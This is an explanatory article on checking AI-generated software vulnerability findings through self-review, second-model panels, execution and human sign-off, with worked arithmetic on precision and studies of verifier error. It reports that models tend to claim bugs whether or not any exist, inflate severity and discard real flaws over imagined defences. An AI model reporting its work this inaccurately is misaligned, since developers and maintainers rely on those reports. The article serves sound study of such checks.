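# How AI-generated security findings are verified: self-review, second models and human sign-off

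## What does an AI-generated security finding claim, and why must it be checked?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a program's owner meant to prevent, such as reading another user's files or running code on a stranger's computer. People have long looked for such flaws by reading code, feeding programs malformed input and running scanners that search for known bad patterns. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now also search for them on a large scale. The AI company Anthropic used its model Mythos Preview to search open-source projects and counted 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities, based on the model's own estimates. Some AI-generated findings are wrong, some repeat earlier reports, and some exaggerate the danger. Toolmakers and software projects therefore check findings before they reach the developer who would have to act on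 them.

A finding is a report that a particular piece of code contains a security flaw, with reasons. OpenAI's *FAQ* for its scanning tool, Codex Security, lists the parts of a finding as a description, a file and location, a criticality rating, a root cause and a suggested repair. A finding that has not yet passed any check is called a candidate. Triage means deciding whether a finding is real, how serious it is, whether it is already known and who should fix it. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to do much of this. They reproduce each issue, judge whether it is a real bug, rate it, and write a report for the project's maintainer, the person who looks after the code.

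### The five claims

Suppose a scanner reads the source code of a photo program and reports a critical flaw. According to the report, the function that opens an image takes a length from the file, which can be as large as about four billion, and copies that many bytes into a space that holds 256 without checking the length first, so an attacker who emails a crafted picture can overwrite the neighbouring memory and run code on the victim's machine.

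That looks like one assertion, but it contains five:

1. The code behaves as described.
2. An attacker can reach it.
3. Reaching it crosses a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one and must be checked.
4. The harm is as severe as stated.
5. Nobody has reported it already.

Any one of these claims can be wrong even if the others are right. If the code turns out to be sound, though, the claims about reach, boundary and severity only describe what would have been true if it were flawed.

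A finding can be wrong about how the code behaves. The length check it reports as missing may sit in a different function, which rejects oversized images before the copying starts. The finding is still right that a stranger's picture reaches the copying code and that a missing check would be disastrous. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, sorted 5,896 false alarms from older scanners and AI tools by cause. In 861 of them, the tool failed to track what happened across function calls. In 3,734, it misidentified the role of some point in the code. A warning can also be accurate about the text of the code and still wrong about the danger. In gpac, one of the projects studied, a scanner called CodeQL issued 6,345 warnings about pointers (memory addresses) that the code used without first testing that they were valid. At least 4,827 of these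 came from a single project convention, in which programmers skip the test for functions that always return a valid pointer.

A bug can be real even if an attacker can't reach it. The photo program, for example, might use the faulty function only for the icons that ship with it, so that no outsider's file ever reaches the function. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare runs such models on its own code, and its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they did better when asked separately whether code is buggy and whether an attacker can reach the bug. Cloudflare's system has a dedicated stage that traces a flaw in a shared library to the programs that use it. Bugs that attackers can't reach still deserve a fix at some point, since another programmer may later reuse the function. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) classifies them as "real but latent".

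Technically correct reports most often fail at the trust boundary. If the photo program is a command-line tool that people run on their own pictures with their own permissions, a crafted picture only lets users run code that they could have run anyway. Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2010) includes a case very close to this invented one. A reporter's sample program passed a function a one-letter text with a claimed length of 9,999,999, and the function crashed. But the program and the function ran at the same level of privilege, so the program had only crashed itself. Raymond (2026), under the same title, describes a newer report that changing certain Windows settings turns off two security features. The report is correct, but only an administrator can change those settings. Raymond compares it to calling a lock insecure because the door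 opens from the inside.

A threat model settles such cases by stating who the attacker is, what they can already do and what they must not be able to do. Threat models differ between projects. *The Linux Kernel threat model* treats a crash caused by a maliciously crafted file-system image as an ordinary bug, because attaching a storage device is already a privileged act. It also treats missing argument checks as ordinary bugs when they have no immediate consequence. An unchecked length can therefore be a critical vulnerability in a mail program's picture viewer but a routine bug in a Linux file-system driver, and a reviewer can't tell which from the faulty line alone. According to the kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, most of the reports that come through the kernel's security team are ordinary bugs that reporters misclassified because they didn't know the threat model.

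Severity is how much harm a flaw could do. It is usually scored from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which in its current versions rates 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or above as critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The NVD also assumes the worst where details are missing, so a flaw published with no details scores 10.0. In the photo program, the image code might run in an isolated process, in which case the overflow would crash only one window.

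AI-generated findings often overstate the severity of real flaws. When Anthropic reported its results, reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The other 493 real findings, more than a quarter of all those assessed, were overrated. OpenAI also reports false positives and overstated severity separately. During Codex Security's trial period, it cut false positives by more than half and overstated severity by more than 90%, but it did not give the starting levels.

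Lastly, a report may be correct but duplicate an earlier one, leaving the maintainer nothing to do. AI makes this more likely because many people run similar models over the same code. The Linux kernel documentation tells reporters to treat any bug they found with AI help as already public, since several researchers tend to find the same bugs at once, often on the same day. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* quotes Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complaining of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things". Duplicates also arise within a single company. Cloudflare set aside 5,442 of the 13,841 findings in its internal system as duplicates.

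### How a model's finding differs from a scanner's alert

Developers were complaining about automated warnings long before language models existed. Static analysis examines code without running it, and traditional tools do this using written rules. A typical rule lists sources, where untrusted data enters a program, and sinks, operations where such data could do harm. The tool raises an alert wherever data can flow from a source to a sink without passing through a cleaning step. A reviewer who doubts an alert can read the rule behind it. In gpac, someone who understood the project's convention could explain thousands of warnings at once.

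A language model reads the code and reasons about what it does instead of working from a list of rules, so it can catch flaws that nobody has written a rule for. Rule-based scanning is known in the industry as static application security testing (SAST), and OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn't Include a SAST Report* (2026) gives an example of a flaw it can miss. A web application checks a redirect address against a list of permitted ones, then decodes it. This code passes a rule that only looks for a check, but the check may no longer constrain the decoded address. Express, a widely used web framework, had a similar vulnerability in 2024.

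OpenAI has a commercial interest here, but independent measurements support the basic point. Li and colleagues tested tools on 155 known flaws in Java programs. The general coding agents Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) detected 64% and 82% of the flaws, respectively, while the rule-based tool CodeQL detected 14%.

An AI-generated finding has no rule behind it to look up. The model gives its reasons in prose, which can be just as fluent when the conclusion is wrong. Werrett (2025), in *Through a Scanner Falsely*, describes an AI code reviewer that reported a critical vulnerability and explained in detail how it would lead to account takeover, though it wasn't exploitable. Cloudflare noticed a more general bias in models, which will report bugs when asked to find them, whether or not the code has any.

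A model may also give different results when it checks the same code twice, whereas a fixed rule gives the same result each time. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* ran 50 models ten times each on 50 publicly known flaws and found that the same model could detect a flaw on one run and miss it on the next. The study used flaws chosen for this behavior, so it shows that the instability exists but not how common it is. Still, a single scan that reports no flaws is weak evidence that the code has none.

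### Why a good scanner can still be mostly wrong

A true positive is a finding that describes a real flaw, and a false positive is one that does not. To apply these definitions, someone must decide which of a finding's five claims have to hold. For example, Mythos Preview reported five findings in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. VulnCheck summarises the outcome as three false positives, one bug that was not a vulnerability, and one confirmed vulnerability. One of the five findings was therefore a true positive, or two if the bug that was not a vulnerability counts.

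Two ratios describe a scanner's performance. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, and recall is the share of the real flaws that get reported:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + missed flaws)

In a hypothetical program of 10,000 functions, 10 contain a flaw. The scanner catches 9 of them, so its recall is 90%. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 sound functions, or about 100. The developer therefore receives about 109 reports, of which only 9, or about 8%, are real, even though the scanner is right about 90% of the flawed functions and 99% of the sound ones.

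Most of the reported flaws are false alarms because the base rate, the share of functions that are flawed to begin with, is low. Even a small error rate on the many sound functions can produce more false alarms than there are real flaws to find. Catching all 10 flaws raises precision only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises it to 47%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about systems that watch networks for break-ins, and concludes that the false alarm rate is what limits them. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt) applies it to AI bug-hunting as a reason not to rely on a model's own claim that its finding is real.

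The same arithmetic shows how much a second check helps. The model that proposes findings is the finder, and the model that judges them is the verifier. If a verifier rejects 90% of the false reports and mistakenly rejects 10% of the real ones, about 8 real and 10 false reports remain. Precision rises from 8% to 45%, and recall falls from 90% to 81%. Another equally good verifier would bring precision to 88% and recall to 73%, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first verifier's, which is hard to achieve with two language models.

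Measured rates of false warnings vary widely. Li and colleagues estimated that, across 24 current open-source projects and modules, 74% of Claude Code's warnings were false for C and C++ code, and 82% for Java. CodeQL's rates were 86% and 77%. Codex's were much lower, at 9% and 32%, but were based on only 22 warnings per group. Codex also labelled the warnings as true or false, including its own. People who checked 621 of these labels agreed with 94% of them, which supports the labels overall but is weaker evidence that Codex judged its own warnings fairly.

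### What the two errors cost

A false report takes up a reviewer's time. Li's team spent more than 150 hours examining 355 warnings by hand, or at least 25 minutes each. At that rate, the 100 false reports in the invented example would take a full working week. A single report can take much longer. Microsoft's security team spent five days on one that looked baseless from the start, because it had to examine every supported version of Windows in case the report pointed to a real problem. This work usually falls to someone other than the sender. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* observes that plausible reports take little effort to generate, while maintainers and security teams have to do the work of validating them.

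When a reviewer wrongly dismisses a real flaw, the flaw stays in the code, and nothing reveals the mistake until someone rediscovers or exploits it. This makes such mistakes hard to count. Cloudflare declines to state a miss rate because nobody has a complete list of the real bugs in a codebase. The kernel's security team complains about noise, but it still asks reporters who are unsure to write in privately, and would rather triage a borderline case than miss a real vulnerability.

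### Which check can test which claim

Four kinds of check are common in these tools. In adversarial self-review, the model that produced a finding, or another copy of it, tries to disprove it. Cross-model checking gives the finding to a model from a different developer or family. Execution means running a proof of concept (an input or small program meant to trigger the claimed flaw) in an isolated environment. Human sign-off requires a person's approval before a specified action, such as disclosing the flaw or merging a fix. Tools combine these checks. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, about the system that became Codex Security, describes a threat model, a scan, an attempt to trigger the flaw in a sandbox, a proposed patch and then human review.

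Running a reported attack is the strongest check, but it proves less than one might expect. The program in the Microsoft example would crash on every run, but it causes the crash itself. Dolan-Gavitt mentions web applications for home storage devices that intentionally let users read any file on the server, so a successful "attack" demonstrates a feature.

| Claim | Self-review | Second model | Execution | Person |
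|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code behaves as described | By rereading the code | By rereading, perhaps with different blind spots | Directly | Yes, slowly |
| An attacker can reach it | By tracing which code calls it | The same | Only if the test starts where an outsider would | Yes, with knowledge of how the software is deployed |
| A trust boundary is crossed | Only against a stated threat model | The same | No | Yes, and people can also settle the threat model |
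| The harm is as severe as stated | A rough opinion | A second opinion | Shows an effect, not how much it matters | Yes, though experts can disagree |
| Nobody has reported it | Only with access to earlier reports | The same | Can show that the current version is already fixed | Yes, by searching records and asking colleagues |

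## How does a tool try to disprove its own findings?

In the basic form of adversarial self-review, a tool instructs the model to read the source code and show that a finding is wrong. The model returns a verdict with reasons, without running any code. Because this takes only model time, tools do it early, before they try an attack or ask a person to look.

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) traces the practice to Self-Refine and Reflexion, two general methods from 2023 in which a model criticises its own output and tries again. They were meant to improve an answer, but revising a false security finding can make it more convincing without making it true. Dolan-Gavitt reported in 2025 that simply asking a model whether a vulnerability was real produced very high false-positive rates. Newer tools instead tell the model to reject the finding if it can, and many of them hide the reasoning behind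 the finding from it.

### One candidate, from claim to verdict

For the invented photo program, the finder reports the unchecked copy at line 212 of the file image.c, rates the flaw critical and adds a page of reasoning. Tools differ in what they do next. The steps here follow *triage*, a file of instructions that Anthropic publishes for its coding agent, Claude Code.

The tool first turns the report into a record with fixed fields, including the file, the line, the kind of flaw, the claimed severity and the preconditions (what must already be true for the attack to work). It also merges duplicates so that it doesn't check the same flaw several times. Vague claims can fail at this point. Trail of Bits' *False Positive Check*, a similar set of instructions from a security company, has the model restate the bug in its own words before doing anything else. According to the instructions, half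 of false positives fail at this step, but they give no count to support the figure.

Next, the tool starts a new copy of the model with an empty memory and gives it the record and read-only access to the code, but not the finder's page of reasoning. This new copy, the verifier, opens line 212 and confirms that the copying works as described. It then searches for every place that calls the function and finds three: the open-file window, the mail preview and the folder import. The first two go through a check at line 88 of header.c, which rejects any picture that declares more than 256 bytes. *triage* requires the verifier to ask, before rejecting a finding, whether each defence covers every path to the dangerous line. This check doesn't, because the folder import, at line 140 of import.c, skips it.

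The verifier must end its reply with a block in a fixed format that gives a verdict (true positive, false positive or cannot verify), a confidence from 0 to 10, the first calling line it read, and a few sentences of reasons that cite files and lines. Here the verdict is "true positive", with all three lines as evidence. By default, two more verifiers judge the same record, and none of the three sees another's answer. If one verifier stops at the header check and votes to reject, the finding is still kept by two votes to one.

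A separate agent then rates the severity. It assumes the flaw is real and lists the preconditions for an attack. Here, the victim must save the picture to disk and then import the folder. Under the rule in *triage*, a finding with no preconditions can be high, one with one or two is medium, and one with three or more is low. A second rating is based on the access an attacker needs, and the lower of the two counts. The flaw drops from critical to medium.

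Rating severity in a separate step stops a tool from treating a flaw as critical just because it is real. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) warns that a model may rate a flaw by its type and inflate the severity to match unless it lists the evidence before choosing a rating. When Agarwal had agents challenge the CVSS scores of nine findings, the agents lowered eight. That fits the general pattern of overrated findings, although agents told to challenge a score might also lower a fair one.

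The finding now goes to a person, or to a test that runs the attack. If two verifiers had stopped at the header check, the tool would have listed the finding as dropped, and a real flaw would have stayed in the program.

### Why the order is to disprove

If a model is only asked to reconsider a finding, the finding stands unless the model happens to notice something against it. That is a weak test for a system known to lean towards confirming bugs, and Trail of Bits warns the model about this bias in its instructions. Telling the model to disprove the finding reverses the starting assumption. Anthropic advises teams to have the verifier assume that each finding is false and look for the reason. *Refuted by Default*, from Dragos, which makes security software for industrial control networks, describes a verifier that rejects a finding whenever it is uncertain.

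VulnHunter, an open-source tool that the American bank Capital One released in July 2026, follows the same order. Its finder starts where an outsider could get in, such as a file upload, and follows the data forward to a dangerous operation. A "falsification engine", as Capital One's *Announcing VulnHunter* calls it, then looks for unsupported assumptions, gaps in the attack path and conditions that would stop the attack.

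The verifier's public prompt includes the claim that about 50% of candidates have historically been false. Schmalbach points out in *Capital One’s Security Agent Tries to Disprove Its Own Findings* that the repository contains no sample, method or baseline for this figure. It is part of an instruction to the model and shouldn't be quoted as a result. It may keep the verifier looking for problems when the first few candidates all seem sound, but the figure stays the same even in a project where nine in ten candidates are real.

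A model told to be harsh on findings may still approve nearly all of them. In GPTLens, an early two-agent system, one agent looked for flaws and the other was told to doubt the first one's claims and reasoning. Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Trial Begin*, tested it on pairs of nearly identical functions, one flawed and one sound. It called both functions vulnerable in 55% of the pairs when it used GPT-4o, and in 89% when it used the older GPT-3.5. These numbers can't be carried over to current tools, because both models are long out of date and GPTLens was designed for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain).

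A verifier can also fail in the opposite way, by rejecting real flaws because of defences it has invented. Oleksii Nikiforov, on the blog nikiforovall, studied the prompts of Anthropic's Claude Security plugin, which tell verifiers to start by assuming that a finding is a false positive. They may accept it only if they confirm a complete attack path, with a file and line for both the attacker's input and the dangerous operation. Nikiforov argues that this instruction needs to be balanced by another, because rejecting a real flaw over an imagined defence is the same mistake as imagining a flaw.

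The verifier in *OpenAnt* (2026) simulates an attacker with realistic capabilities and assesses whether the attack would succeed. An objection to a finding therefore counts only if it identifies something that would hinder that attacker.

These instructions go to a separate agent because they interfere with the search for flaws. When Anthropic asked its finders to verify as well, they discarded real flaws that a separate step would have confirmed. Dragos forbids its finders to filter at all. Agarwal partly disagrees and requires every finder to explain why a candidate might not be exploitable before reporting it. The two positions are compatible if the finder writes the objection down and reports the candidate anyway. Nobody has published a comparison that would show which approach works better, and Agarwal didn't test the rule separately from the rest of the system.

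### What the verifier gets to see

Anthropic warns that a verifier that sees the finder's reasoning may agree with it instead of testing the claim, an effect called anchoring. Its guide therefore recommends running the verifier in a new container with no shared files or conversation history and giving it only the code and the written finding or proof of concept. Claude Code can also create a helper by copying the current agent, including its memory. The *triage* instructions forbid this for verifiers because the copy would already hold the other findings and any earlier verdicts.

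Dragos says that withholding the finder's reasoning improved its results more than everything else combined, but it gives no figures. Agarwal describes a case consistent with this. Three agents checking wolfSSL, an encryption library, read the same specification and all got the order of some bytes wrong. A reviewer with a fresh context caught the error, but it was also a more capable model, so it's unclear whether the fresh context or the better model made the difference.

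Designers disagree about how much of a finding to pass on to the verifier. Dragos gives its verifier a file, a line and a guess at the severity. *triage* includes the finder's description and attack scenario, marked as a claim to check. The Claude Security plugin can check findings from another scanner, but Anthropic warns that the plugin is more likely to reject a real finding if it is described in only a few words, so users have reason to read the rejected findings themselves.

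Dragos found a second problem with giving verifiers bare claims. Each verifier had to work out the system from scratch, including who can reach what and which defences already exist, and their verdicts were inconsistent. One would find a login check and reject a claim, while another would miss the same check and pass a near-identical claim. Dragos now writes a threat model, with a catalogue of existing defences, before the search begins. All the verifiers work from this threat model, and they still don't see the finder's argument.

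That shared description can mislead all the verifiers at once. Anthropic tells users of its plugin to supply only notes they trust, because a wrong statement can hide a vulnerability. The plugin also takes into account statements about trusted users and intended behaviour in a project's README and security policy. In the photo program, a note that "the header check covers every picture" could have led all three verifiers to drop a real flaw.

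Once a finding has passed the other checks, Dragos shows the full argument for it to one agent, the "cynic", which looks for flaws in the argument instead of the code. For example, the argument may rest on an unstated assumption that the attacker has privileged access, or the demonstration may prove a different bug from the one claimed. A verifier given only a file and line could not catch such faults. Dragos prints the cynic's comments unedited beside the finding, so the engineer who has to decide also sees the objections.

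### Panels, and how Claude Security uses them

Anthropic offers Claude Security as a managed service for companies and as a plugin for Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, every finding in the managed service goes through adversarial verification before it reaches the customer, whose team can edit the threat model that determines what is worth flagging. The plugin's source is public, so outsiders have described how it works in more detail.

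gmagazine lists six phases in version 0.10.0 of the plugin:

1. Divide the repository into components.
2. Write a threat model for each component.
3. Search each component for four families of flaw: injection and input handling, authentication and access, memory safety, and cryptography and secrets.
4. Sweep for anything the search didn't cover.
5. Put every candidate to a panel of three verifiers.
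6. At the highest effort setting, attack the survivors again.

Nikiforov counted seven types of agent in the plugin, each with only the tools its job requires. The agent that maps the repository can read and search files but can't run anything. Only the agent that writes patches can edit files, and a different agent judges whether the patch is right.

One of the panel's three members concentrates on whether an attacker can reach the code, another on the harm, and the third on the defences. Nikiforov considers this better than three identical sceptics, which is plausible, since copies with the same prompt are likely to look in the same places. But all three use the same model, so their mistakes are still not independent.

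A candidate needs two of the panel's three votes to survive. If the vote is unanimous, the report may give the finding high confidence, while a split vote limits it to medium. Majority voting is an imperfect fit for a panel whose members check different things, because the member that concentrates on defences may find one that works and still be outvoted. The highest effort setting in that version sent split votes to a new panel. Every surviving candidate then went to one more agent, which had to give the strongest reason for rejecting it.

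Ordinary code counts the votes, so a model can't override the threshold. If one of the three votes is missing, the plugin drops the candidate and logs its identifier. *triage* instead reruns a failed verifier, and if the rerun also fails, it uses the remaining votes. Users can choose in advance whether *triage* drops tied findings, to reduce false alarms, or keeps them for manual testing, to reduce misses.

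Anthropic has since changed the effort settings. As of December 2026, its documentation lists low, medium and high. A user who pays for high effort gets more searching of the same code, and so perhaps more candidate findings, but findings go through the same verification at all three settings.

### A verdict and a reason for every candidate

A model that receives forty candidates may return only thirty-six verdicts, and the four unexamined candidates then look the same as rejections. VulnHunter guards against this by making the verifier list every candidate in a manifest before filling in a verdict for each. If any candidate lacks a verdict, the verification counts as failed. *triage* likewise requires every finding it receives to appear exactly once in its output. If a finding names no file that the tool can locate, the tool can't check it, so it records zero confidence and flags it for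 human review.

Rejections need evidence as much as acceptances do, because a wrongly rejected flaw disappears from view. VulnHunter's verifier must cite a file and line to call a candidate false, and must recheck every call site before downgrading a candidate. In the photo program, the verifier that voted to reject would have had to cite line 88 of header.c. Anyone who looked for that line's callers could see that the folder import isn't among them. Without the citation, a reviewer would have to repeat the whole search to find the mistake. Schmalbach suggests that buyers of such tools start with the table of rejected candidates, which shows whether the tool follows every call site and whether candidates vanish between stages.

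A verifier may reject an accurate claim for policy reasons. *triage* has 16 rules for such rejections. For example, the verifier must reject reports about outdated dependencies, which another process handles. It must also reject attacks that rely on settings only the system's operator controls, unless the user has marked those settings as untrusted. The verifier cites the rule's number, so a reader can tell a policy decision from a factual one.

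Nikiforov found that just over half of the prompt for Anthropic's simpler command, /security-review, is about what not to report, and infers that each exclusion came from a bad finding on a real project. Such rules reduce noise, but they can also remove flaws that matter to some people. One rule in *triage* excludes open redirects, which let an attacker use a trusted site's link to send visitors elsewhere. OpenAI's example, in which a program checks a redirect address before decoding it, is a flaw of this kind.

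### Agents that argue for and against

If every reviewer is told to reject findings, nobody is responsible for catching wrong rejections. Some designs therefore assign agents to defend findings as well as agents to reject them.

The first two stages of Agarwal's Refute-or-Promote pair "creative" agents, which argue that a candidate is exploitable, with "adversarial" agents, which argue that it isn't. Stage A uses one creative agent and two adversarial ones. The adversarial agents see the claim but not the creative agent's case for it. A candidate survives only if the creative agent produces a plausible attack and neither adversarial agent produces a refutation grounded in the code. One good refutation is therefore enough to reject a candidate, whereas the Claude Security plugin needs two votes out of three. The stricter rule suits a factual question, because a defence that works on every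 path rules out the attack no matter how many agents overlooked it. However, one confident mistake can also cause the system to discard a real flaw.

Stage B uses two creative agents and three adversarial ones, and gives them different information. One adversarial agent sees everything so far, another sees only the claim, and the third, from a more capable tier of model, gets a selective summary. Agarwal gives less weight to agreement among agents that have read the same material than to a different conclusion from an agent that starts without that context. Claims that survive go on to testing and to a critic from a different model family.

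Agarwal ran the system on about 171 candidates. Stage A rejected about 63% of them, and stage B rejected about 42% of the rest, which left roughly 37. Agarwal assigned the rejections to stages afterwards and never removed a stage to see what would change. Dragos similarly reports that 60 to 90% of its raw candidates are rejected before a person sees them. These rates measure how much a filter rejects, not how many of the rejections were correct.

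Agarwal's agents wrongly rejected at least one real flaw, an integer overflow (an arithmetic result too large for its storage) in the colour-management library lcms2. They rejected it unanimously because triggering it seemed to take a file of at least 174 megabytes, which an attacker could hardly deliver. A creative agent, given the different task of searching for other file dimensions that would trigger the bug, got the file down to 4.8 kilobytes. The system had no automatic way to reconsider a rejected candidate, so a person had to override the verdict. The flaw is now public as CVE-2026-41254.

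VulTrial, a system by Widyasari and colleagues, runs a debate modelled on a court. A "security researcher" agent acts as prosecutor and lists the possible flaws in a function. A "code author" agent either refutes each charge or concedes it and proposes a fix. A moderator summarises both sides, and a review board rules each claim valid, invalid or partially valid and assigns a severity. VulTrial flags the function only if the board rules at least one claim valid, rates its severity high and recommends an immediate fix. The code author argues against the claims and a separate board decides them, whereas in GPTLens the critic did both.

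In one example, a function failed to reject negative positions in a list, which let an attacker read data outside it. The security researcher reported this flaw and claimed a second, involving unsupported data types. The code author conceded the first and refuted the second, since the code already handled such types safely. The board agreed with the code author on both points but still ruled the second claim partially valid, because future changes to the code might make it true. The second claim was not flagged only because this ruling did not meet the threshold for flagging.

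VulTrial's agents read one another's arguments, while Agarwal's opposing agents work in parallel without answering each other. Agarwal wanted to keep agents from persuading one another, and cites research in which one persuasive agent overrode a majority. Extra rounds of debate did not improve VulTrial's results with GPT-4o. VulTrial's agents also see only the function in question, so a defender in the photo program's case could not have cited the header check in another file or the import path that skips it.

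VulTrial judged both functions in a pair correctly 18.6% of the time with GPT-4o, about twice as often as a single prompt to the same model. Widyasari's team then trained individual agents on 50 example pairs, and training the code-author agent made its side too strong. It had conceded about twice as many charges as it refuted, but after training it refuted four for every one it conceded. The share of pairs in which VulTrial wrongly called both functions vulnerable fell from 41% to 9%, but the share in which it wrongly called both safe rose from 29% to 72%.

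## How often does self-review reach the right verdict?

When Widyasari's team trained VulTrial's defender, one kind of error fell and the other rose. This trade-off applies to any check that rejects findings, so describing a check takes two numbers, the share of real flaws it keeps (s) and the share of false candidates it lets through (f). A perfect check would have s = 1 and f = 0. The result also depends on p, the share of candidates that were real before the check.

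### The arithmetic of a filter

Of all the candidates, a share ps is real and passes the check, and a share (1 − p)f is false and passes anyway. Therefore:

precision after the check = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 20 of 100 candidate findings are real, and self-review keeps 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones. It passes 18 real and 16 false findings, so precision rises from 20% to about 53%. Only two of the 66 findings it rejects are real.

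A program that rejected 66 candidates at random would have the same rejection rate. It would keep about 7 real findings and 27 false ones, losing 13 of the 20 real flaws and leaving precision at 20%. A high rejection rate alone therefore doesn't show that the check is accurate. It may only mean that the finder produced many false candidates. If 80 of the 100 candidates had been real, the good check would have rejected only 24.

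Odds make checks easier to compare. Before the check, the odds that a candidate is real are p to 1 − p, and the check multiplies them by s ÷ f. In the example, that factor is 4.5, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 4.5 to 4. For the random program, the factor is 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

The contents of the reject pile follow from the same numbers:

real share of the rejects = p(1 − s) ÷ (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

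This comes to 3% in the example. If 80 of 100 candidates were real, the same check would reject 8 real findings and 16 false ones, so a third of the rejected findings would be real. Rejected findings are therefore more worth rechecking when the finder is better.

The best-known rejection rates come from Refute-or-Promote. Agarwal's system rejected about 135 of its roughly 171 security candidates (79%). It rejected 25 of the 30 candidates (83%) from lcms2 and wolfSSL, the two projects where Agarwal applied the finished method. These rates aren't enough to calculate p, s or f. In two other campaigns, on Chrome's V8 engine and the AI tool Langflow, the review rejected the candidates and the campaigns produced no findings. Either worthless candidates or an overly harsh filter could explain that result.

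The evidence is better for the findings that survived. They led to four CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), one still under embargo, and to eight merged security fixes without a CVE. But nobody rechecked the rejected candidates as a group, so the system's recall is unknown. The lcms2 flaw that a person rescued came from one of the two campaigns behind the 83% figure, in which only five candidates survived, so wrongly rejecting even one real flaw matters. Agarwal also worked alone, revised the rules along the way and never ran the system with a part removed, so the rates can't be credited to any one feature of the design.

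### What models discarded from one codebase

To measure s, someone has to examine the rejected findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, did this on a larger scale than anyone else discussed here. They had 24 configurations, each a model plus the software it uses to read files and run commands, scan the same production codebase twice. The scans covered about 150 files of a gateway that passes requests to AI models, which the paper calls Conduit because some of its flaws are still unpatched. The flaws were not public at the time, so the models couldn't recall published reports of them, although they may have seen the source code in training.

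The scanner was DeepSec, an open-source tool from Vercel Labs. It uses pattern matching to pick out suspicious files, has an agent investigate them, then has the same model recheck each finding in a new session. The recheck instructions closely resemble those of the tools in the previous section, and the model is not allowed to run anything.

Nobody had a list of Conduit's real flaws, so Galea Curmi and Wilde built one. They split reports that bundled several claims and merged reports that described the same root cause in different words. A model from a different family then reviewed the source code for each new finding, and a proof of concept had to work on an isolated copy of the program. The final list has 1,091 entries, of which 841 are real (ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities), 243 are false and 7 are uncertain. Together, the 24 configurations found 265 security flaws and 511 other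 defects.

Requiring a working proof is a much firmer standard than relying on another model's opinion. But the project's maintainers did not judge the findings, and they might accept some of the risks or already block some attacks with network rules that don't appear in the source. The labels are therefore more reliable on whether the code misbehaves than on trust boundaries and severity.

The audit of rejected findings covered two runs from each of 12 of the models. In these runs, the models explicitly rejected 1,232 of their own reports as false. Later review classed 680 of those reports as real, 541 as false and 11 as uncertain, so the models' rejections were wrong more often than right.

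The 680 reports overstate the loss, because many of them described a flaw that the same run had kept under another report. After merging duplicates, the runs had kept 3,979 real findings and lost 455, which puts s at about 90%. Both totals count a flaw once for each run that found it, so they exceed the number of distinct flaws. The discarded reports included 27 flaws that were new to the whole list, and the proof worked for all 27.

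Another 118 reports dropped out because the recheck left no verdict on them. By subtraction, 97 of these (82%) were real. That is close to the share of real findings among all the candidates, as one would expect if the verdicts went missing for technical reasons unrelated to the findings. In that case, a tool that treats a missing verdict as a rejection discards findings at random.

### Equal precision, unequal losses

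Galea Curmi and Wilde also give a false-report rate for each configuration, meaning the share of kept findings that later review rejected, left uncertain or could not prove. For security findings, the rate ran from 5.5% to 34.5% across the 24 configurations. For six of the audited models, the false-report rate and the losses had little relation to each other.

| Model | Real findings kept by self-review | False reports among the security findings kept |
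|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 98.2% | 5.9% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 96.8% | 8.6% |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | 93.1% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | 87.2% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.4% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 77.4% | 5.5% |

During self-review, DeepSeek V4 Pro discarded 23% of the real findings it had made, while GPT-5.6 Sol discarded 2%. The two models would look equally good if judged only by the reports that reached a developer. Grok 4.6 rejected only nine reports in two runs, so it lost few real findings even though all nine were real.

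The study gives no value for f, but its tables allow a rough estimate. The false-report rates imply that the 24 audited runs kept about 700 false findings and rejected 541 false reports. On that estimate, self-review let through more than half of the false candidates and raised precision only from about 78% to about 85%. The estimate compares merged findings with unmerged reports, so it could be off by a fair amount. If it is right, self-review multiplied the odds that a finding was real by about 1.6, far less than the 4.5 in the invented example.

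Two smaller experiments found gains of similar size. *ABSENTIA* (2026) describes a tool that looks for missing permission checks in web applications. Adding a step that tries to disprove the tool's findings cut the number of reports by a third and raised precision from 40.5% to 50.8%, while the number of known flaws detected changed by one. That precision was measured by a model. A human expert also judged 73 of the findings without seeing the model's verdicts, but the sample was too small to confirm the gain. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) reports 20 runs of an attack-testing agent with and without a model verifier, under a plan registered in advance. Median precision was 47.1% with the verifier and 35.3% without it, and recall did not differ significantly. The targets were deliberately vulnerable practice systems, and people have yet to check the labels. The odds that a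 reported finding was correct improved by a factor of about 1.5 in the first experiment and 1.6 in the second. All three estimates show a modest improvement, though figures this rough could agree by chance.

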